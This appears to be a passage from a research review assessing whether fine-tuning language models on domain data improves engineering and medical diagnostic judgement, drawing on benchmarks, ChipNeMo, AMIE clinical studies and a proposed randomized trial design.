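Even the strongest general models often fail to produce a valid change. Claude Opus 4.7 met 67.8% of the criteria, but only 30.8% of its answers were fully valid. Some questions listed conditions to protect as well as a goal. Claude reached the goal in 71 answers to these questions, but in 25 of them it failed to show that all the conditions still held.

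### Why fine-tuning might lower judgement scores

The drop doesn't prove that the models lost any engineering understanding, because they may only have learned to write less. Two thirds of the questions in *EngIntervene* have a single option as their answer, and if the training data had a similar mix, most examples would have trained the models to reply very briefly. For example, a question might ask how coolant gets from a tank to a bearing, with marks for naming the pump, the filter and the valve and for putting them in order. A one-line answer could be correct and still miss most of the marks. The largest falls were on the relating questions, which fits this explanation.

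Other experiments make it plausible that the fine-tuned models lost marks because their answers were too short. In the medical fine-tuning tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues, most of the apparent loss of general knowledge came from answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The appendix to *EngIntervene* doesn't settle the question, because it breaks down marks only for unadapted models and gives no answer lengths. Asking the fine-tuned models for fuller answers, or adding some long worked answers to the training data, would be an easy way to test this.

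The models might also have stopped reasoning before they answered. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before the final answer. Most fine-tuning examples contain only the answer, so training on them can teach a model to skip the steps. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured this by using LoRA to fine-tune four open-weight reasoning models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on chemistry answers that included explanations but no separate trace.

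On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and an NVIDIA model ended up producing no usable reasoning traces, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. On school mathematics, which was not in the training data, Qwen3-8B could still reason but did so less often. It reasoned in 60% of its answers, and 98% of those were correct. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so it was right only about half the time when it skipped the reasoning.

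The simplest remedy is to leave the missing trace out of the loss, as fine-tuning already does with the user's question. This preserved much of the reasoning in three of the four models. The fourth, OLMo 3, kept stopping partway through its traces, and training it on traces written by GPT-5 mini made that worse.

Lost reasoning can't explain the whole *EngIntervene* result, because Qwen2.5-VL doesn't write separate reasoning traces and its scores also fell. It may have contributed to the much larger fall in Qwen3.5 4B, if that model was reasoning during the test. Scores for two unadapted versions of Qwen3-VL 8B in *EngIntervene* suggest that reasoning matters more for design changes than for identification. The "thinking" version scored 42.7% on the criteria for design changes and the ordinary version 27.5%, while their identification scores were almost the same (49.2% and 49.7%).

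Small size and LoRA are weaker explanations. Hitachi trained all the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model, and its reasoning step did not improve either. That step did not get worse, however, so the larger model, full training or added general text may have prevented a fall like the one in *EngIntervene*. *EngIntervene* limits its finding to its own training set-up. Its experiment shows that training a model to imitate reference answers can raise recognition scores while lowering judgement scores, but not that every form of further training would do so.

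### A mechanism model that improved at both

In *MechBench*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a partial exception in a narrow field of robotics, parallel mechanisms. A parallel mechanism is a platform held up by several jointed limbs, like the moving base of many flight simulators. The platform's possible movements depend on all the limbs together, so an engineer can't work them out by examining each limb separately.

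The benchmark's standard part tests professional knowledge with 1,791 questions, about 62% of them on how mechanisms move and how to model them. Its challenge part has 550 questions that ask a model to analyse a particular mechanism or design one. A program checks the geometry of the result, so a plausible-sounding answer isn't enough.

Xia and colleagues built MechGPT from the base version of Qwen3-8B, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. They gave it one pass of continued pre-training on 9,869 documents, nearly all research papers, and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on questions and answers from papers, textbooks and course materials. To limit leakage, they excluded the source of each test question, and every rewrite of it, from the training data.

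| Model | Standard questions | Challenge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base version | 41 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, chat version | 50 | 3.3 |
| MechGPT | 62 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 59.7 |

The two Qwen scores on standard questions are averages calculated from the topic scores. MechGPT gained on both the standard and challenge parts, so further training can improve analysis as well as recall. About four fifths of its gain over the base version on the challenge part came from one task, working out how a given mechanism can move, on which it scored 20.4 and the base version scored 4.0.

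Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format. The checking program gives zero to any mechanism that doesn't follow the required structure, and the chat version scored lower than the base version on the challenge part despite having more knowledge. MechGPT's analysis was also shallow. On 214 questions about movement, it gave the right number of independent movements 46% of the time but described their exact directions correctly only 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol described the directions correctly 24% of the time.

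MechGPT did worse on other tasks. It scored 25.0 at completing a partly specified mechanism, compared with 51.9 for the base version. On the standard questions about diagnosis and missing information, it scored 61.1, below the chat version's 66.4, but it beat the chat version on every other topic. Every model scored zero on the 35 questions asking for a mechanism that follows a specified path, although valid designs exist for all of them.

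Experts re-marked each model's answers to 150 of the standard questions, and their marks show a similar split. MechGPT beat the chat version 79.6 to 62.0 on multiple choice but scored lower, 60.7 to 65.7, when the models had to write their own answers.

Both training stages used ordinary documents and worked answers, as in Hitachi's study. Xia and colleagues don't report results for each stage separately, so it's unclear whether the papers or the worked answers helped with the analysis.

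### Training on the diagnosis itself

Clearer gains in diagnosis come from studies that trained models to diagnose. Hitachi's automotive model is not from one of these studies. Kumar and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions, question answering, sentence completion and summarising, which don't separate judgement from recall.

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes a system that writes fault reports on rotating machinery. Its developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, which took six minutes on a single consumer graphics card. In 200 test reports, the adapted model invented no quantities, and in 192 it worded its confidence appropriately. The same model did worse on both faithfulness and wording when it was instead prompted with detailed rules, or with the rules and an example report. The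 improvement is useful to a maintenance team, but the tests measured how the model reported a finding, not whether it found the right fault.

*Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) comes closer to a test of judgement. When a computer system fails, the model reads evidence that software has prepared from the system's monitoring data, then must name the component at fault, the type of fault and when it happened. Given the same prompt, Qwen3-4B did better with a LoRA adapter than without one. Because nothing else differed, the gain must come from the training. On four datasets, the full system matched or beat every rival, including agents built on GPT-5 mini that could query the raw data. In one breakdown, though, a fine-tuned rival with 14 billion parameters did better on incidents with a single fault.

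Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *DiagLoop*, went further and trained the steps of a diagnosis separately. Because real fault records are scarce and most give only the conclusion, the researchers had a large model invent cases by starting from a cause, such as a cooling valve stuck closed, and writing the readings that would follow. The model should make fewer mistakes this way, since working out the consequences of a known cause should be easier than finding the cause from the readings.

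A checker then compares each case with expert-written rules about the symptoms of each fault. Suppose a control system signals the valve to open, but the valve's position sensor still reads "closed". A dirty cooling coil could explain poor cooling but not that reading, so a diagnosis that keeps the dirty coil as a possible cause fails the check.

The model in training, which has 8 billion parameters, must answer each case in three stages: summarise the symptoms, build a chain from cause to symptoms, and name the cause while ruling out alternatives. Training proceeds as follows:

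1. The model makes one pass of supervised fine-tuning over the checked cases.
2. It answers new cases without help, and the checker finds the earliest stage that failed.
3. If the failure came before the last stage, the large model rewrites only the failed stage, and the model in training continues from there.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards only what the model itself wrote after the correction.
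5. The large model writes more cases of the kinds that the model got wrong, and the cycle repeats.

The reward in the fourth step is

$$R = \sum_{g \ge b}\ \sum_{k \in K_g} \lambda_k\, k - \mu U$$

Here b is the first stage that the model wrote after the correction, K_g is the set of criteria for stage g, and each criterion k is worth 1 if met and 0 if not. The weights λ are largest for a valid causal chain and an adequate root cause. U counts statements that neither the readings nor the rules support, and μ sets the penalty for them. For example, if the model built a wrong causal chain, it receives a corrected one and earns marks only for what it then does itself, naming the cause and excluding the alternatives.

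Zhang and colleagues count a diagnosis as correct only if the whole path from symptoms to cause is right. Their model beat the best conventionally trained one by 11.6 percentage points on eight industrial systems and by 5.5 on ten categories of disease. It also did better than the commercial models tested, even when those had the written rules in their prompts, so practice at applying the rules added something beyond the rules themselves.

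Another control deliberately mismatched the new cases with the model's weaknesses. The full method beat it by 3.9 points in industry and 2.3 in medicine. In industry, that leaves about 7.7 of the 11.6 points for the other parts of the method, such as the checked cases and the rewards for separate stages. A team that skipped the targeting of weaknesses would probably keep most of the benefit.

This works like the simulators and test programs described earlier, except that written rules do the checking. For the cracked lifting lug, a welding engineer could write down how hydrogen cracks and solidification cracks differ in timing and position. A large model could then generate hundreds of cases that differ only in where and when the crack appeared, and the model in training would have to explain each difference.

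The method works only if someone can write such rules. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the model can handle new configurations of faults that the rules already cover. The rules would not cover a crack with a cause nobody had thought to include, or a choice between two sound repairs when one costs more and the other takes the crane out of service for a week.

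## Tests with practising professionals

Most of the tests described so far scored what a model wrote. At work, an engineer or doctor reads the answer before deciding what to do, and may ignore good advice or catch bad advice. Thomson Reuters' editors and Hitachi's JP1 expert rated answers but didn't act on them. Even when professionals find a system useful, the reason may be its search tool or interface rather than its further training.

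### Chip designers and ChipNeMo

NVIDIA's 2023 ChipNeMo study separates these influences better than most later work. Liu and colleagues tested an assistant for chip designers on 88 questions that designers wrote from internal documents. A search system could add eight passages from a store of 67,000 to the prompt. Evaluators rated each answer on a seven-point scale.

Two of the models started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and went through the same general chat training. Only one of them had continued pre-training on NVIDIA's documents and code, so comparing them isolates the effect of that step.

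| Model | Rating without retrieval | Rating with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with general chat training | 1.99 | 3.46 |
| The same with continued pre-training (ChipNeMo) | 5.12 | 5.68 |
| GPT-4 | 2.84 | 4.52 |

Continued pre-training alone added 3.13 points and retrieval alone added 1.47. Together they added 3.69, less than the sum of 4.60, so they partly supplied the same knowledge. Even when the search found the right passages, ChipNeMo scored 6.02 and Llama 2 only 3.68. One example question, which asks for the support "DL" for a build problem, suggests why. The right passage names the DL without explaining what a DL is. NVIDIA's engineers know the abbreviation, and a model trained on their documents has probably learned it too.

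Engineers also took 25 hard scripting tasks from real use for each of two design tools and scored the generated scripts from 0 to 10. Llama 2 scored 0 and 0.2. ChipNeMo scored 1.4 and 2.4, and adding 1,430 worked examples by experts to its chat training raised its scores to 3.6 and 2.9, which still left engineers with a lot to fix. Adding retrieval lowered the scores to 2.3 and 0.8, although it had helped with easy scripts.

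Recommending who should handle a bug was the task closest to making a decision. Continued pre-training raised the average rating from 4.73 to 5.45, but adding the expert examples lowered it to 4.27. GPT-4 scored 6.00. The test included only 30 bugs, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

The four people who evaluated the chatbot had also designed it, supplied training examples and co-written the paper, so they weren't neutral judges. The ratings also don't measure whether the chatbot saved time or improved designs. Llama 2 and the GPT-4 of 2023 are far weaker than current models, so the gains may be smaller today, although NVIDIA's internal documents are presumably still missing from general models' training data.

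### Medical models and hospital records

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested models on the records of 2,400 patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). In one version of the test, the model received all the findings and only had to name the condition. In the other, it started with the patient's account and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans before diagnosing the condition and recommending treatment.

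Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients from the full findings. The German doctors, who were still in specialist training, averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. Five models with 70 billion parameters, all derived from Llama 2, scored 16 to 25 points lower than the doctors on average. Two of the five, Clinical Camel and Meditron, had extra medical training and had matched or beaten ChatGPT on medical exams, but neither was significantly better overall than the three general models. Meditron diagnosed most of the patients with cholecystitis as having "gallstones", which leaves out the inflammation.

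The medical models could not complete the version in which they had to request information, because their developers had not trained them to follow new instructions. Hager and colleagues dropped them from the rest of the study. The three general models completed it, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points, to between 45.5% and 54.9%. They also often misread laboratory results. Given a value and its normal range, they recognised a low result 27% to 70% of the time, depending on the model.

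This design only partly isolates the effect of medical training. All five models received the same findings and used no retrieval, but the general models had instruction training that the medical ones lacked. The study therefore can't show whether medical training would help an instruction-following model choose the right tests. It also compared doctors with models, and no doctor used a model's advice.

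Newer general models are much better at such cases. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, an evaluation at a single institution, found that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 kept high diagnostic accuracy on complex cases.

### AMIE with doctors and actors

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) began as a fine-tuned model, trained on real and simulated medical conversations and on sets of medical questions. In the simulations, AMIE talked to a model playing a patient, a critic suggested improvements, and the improved conversations went into the next round of fine-tuning.

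In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had 20 clinicians work on 302 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case, and each listed possible diagnoses without help. They then revised their lists, one using search engines and medical references and the other, chosen at random, using AMIE as well.

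The clinicians' final lists contained the correct diagnosis in 51.7% of cases with AMIE and 44.4% with search. Both groups took about seven minutes to revise a list. Clinicians using AMIE added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and removed it in 11, while those using search added it in 37 and removed it in 12. AMIE alone included the correct diagnosis in 59.1% of cases, so the clinicians could have gained more from it. They asked it roughly three short questions per case.

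Unlike the ChipNeMo ratings, this trial measured whether professionals reached better conclusions. But it compared AMIE with search, and no clinician used the same model without its medical training. In an automatic comparison on 70 cases, AMIE did better than GPT-4 except on the first diagnosis in the list, but GPT-4 isn't AMIE's base model.

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in 159 typed consultations with actors playing patients. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and its diagnoses were more accurate. AMIE diagnosed about as well from transcripts of the doctors' conversations as from its own, so its advantage came from interpreting the answers rather than asking better questions. Fine-tuning may have improved this interpretation, but AMIE also reasoned through several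 steps before each reply, and the study didn't separate the two effects. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they weren't used to consulting by text chat.

### AMIE in a real clinic

AMIE's latest clinical results come from a version without medical fine-tuning. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it at a primary care practice in Boston. This version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team adapted through prompts and a fixed sequence of conversation stages, with feedback from clinicians. After 50 conversations, they switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were too slow.

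Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a doctor watched on a video call. The doctor they later saw received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 also attended the appointment. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though Brodeur and colleagues describe three in which a doctor added a clarification or correction. In one of these, AMIE had said that a past operation was still to come.

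Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the records. AMIE's list had included it in 88 of the 98 cases and put it first in 55. Evaluators who didn't know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

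The accuracy figure may be somewhat too high. In 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it was based on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases than in the 46 that a test had confirmed.

According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors who had read a transcript said it helped them prepare in 33 of 44 visits. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients received better care.

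*The Lancet* published the study in October, and Schaekermann (2026) announced it in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The study suggests that a strong general model with careful prompting can be good enough to test in a clinic, but it is not evidence for medical fine-tuning.

Google's other recent studies also compare whole systems with doctors. The version in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* adds clinical guidelines to its prompt. In 100 simulated multi-visit cases, it matched 21 primary care doctors on overall management and, Google reports, wrote more precise plans that followed the guidelines more closely. In August, Palepu (2026) described a version that holds video consultations, which was also tested in simulation.

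A larger trial with real patients is under way. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced that Google and the healthcare provider Included Health would compare AI with standard practice across the United States. The results could show whether the AI helps patients, but they won't show what further training adds, because the comparison is with ordinary care.

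### Engineering, plant operation and maintenance

We found no trial from 2025 or 2026 in which engineers, plant operators or maintenance staff worked with an adapted model and researchers measured their decisions or the consequences. The available studies cover only exams, output checks and reports of deployment.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) found that fine-tuning and retrieval together brought an open-weight model close to nuclear reactor operators' level on engineering fundamentals. The exam section it used has no questions on regulations, a plant's technical specifications or emergency procedures. The paper recommends using such a model only to assist operators. Each fine-tuned version came from a single training run, so differences of two or three points between versions could be due to chance.

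*One Request, Multiple Experts* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 1,680 examples to adjust a computer model of a power distribution network as instructed. The fine-tuned version made the requested changes correctly far more often than the original Qwen3-8B and two general models, which is good evidence that the training taught this task. The paper didn't test whether the fine-tuned model would help network operators run the grid better.

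Maintenance studies have the same gap. The tests in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* and Kumar and colleagues' tests of their automotive model evaluated the models' output but not what technicians did after reading it.

Alibaba's marketplace trials come closest to measuring consequences, but they measure sales, and a customer can buy a pump that is wrong for the job.

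### A trial that would isolate the training

To measure what further training adds, a trial needs two models that differ only in that training. Following ChipNeMo, a team could take two copies of a base model, continue pre-training one on the firm's documents, and give both the same instruction training. Both would then use the same interface and search the same documents. The team should tune the prompt for each copy separately, since Jeong and colleagues found that tuning it only for the adapted model made that model look much better.

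The cases could be past faults whose cause an inspection or laboratory later confirmed. They should be more recent than any document in the training data. For each case, an engineer would write down a diagnosis and a repair, read the model's advice, and then keep or revise the answer. As in the study by McDuff and colleagues, recording the first answer lets researchers count the decisions that the advice made worse.

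Software would randomly choose whether the base or the adapted model advises on each case, without telling the engineers or the people marking their decisions. Every engineer would use each model for half of their cases, and equal numbers of engineers would handle each case with each model, so that a skilled engineer or an easy fault doesn't favour one model. An engineer might still learn a fact from the adapted model and use it later with the base model, so each engineer's cases should involve different machines and faults.

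A decision would count as correct only if it removed the fault and broke none of the hard limits, such as the maximum preheat for a steel. If the share of correct decisions is $p_b$ with the base model and $p_a$ with the adapted one, the number of decisions needed with each model is roughly

$$n \approx 7.84\,\frac{p_b(1-p_b)+p_a(1-p_a)}{(p_a-p_b)^2}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% threshold, the trial needs about 353 decisions with each model. Thirty-six engineers handling 20 cases each could supply enough for both models. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 decisions with each model. The trial should also use many different faults, because the formula treats decisions as independent and hundreds of decisions about the same ten faults would show little about other faults.

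For a third group of decisions, the professionals could use the strongest general model the firm can rent, with the same documents and tools. The difference between the first two groups shows what the training added, and the third shows whether the training was worthwhile.

If the adapted model did better on past faults, the firm could continue the random assignment on live repair jobs and use its maintenance records to compare repeat failures and hours of downtime. A senior engineer would have to approve every repair, as a doctor watched every AMIE conversation. Because that engineer would stop some of the worst advice before it did damage, the firm should also record each rejected recommendation and which model made it.
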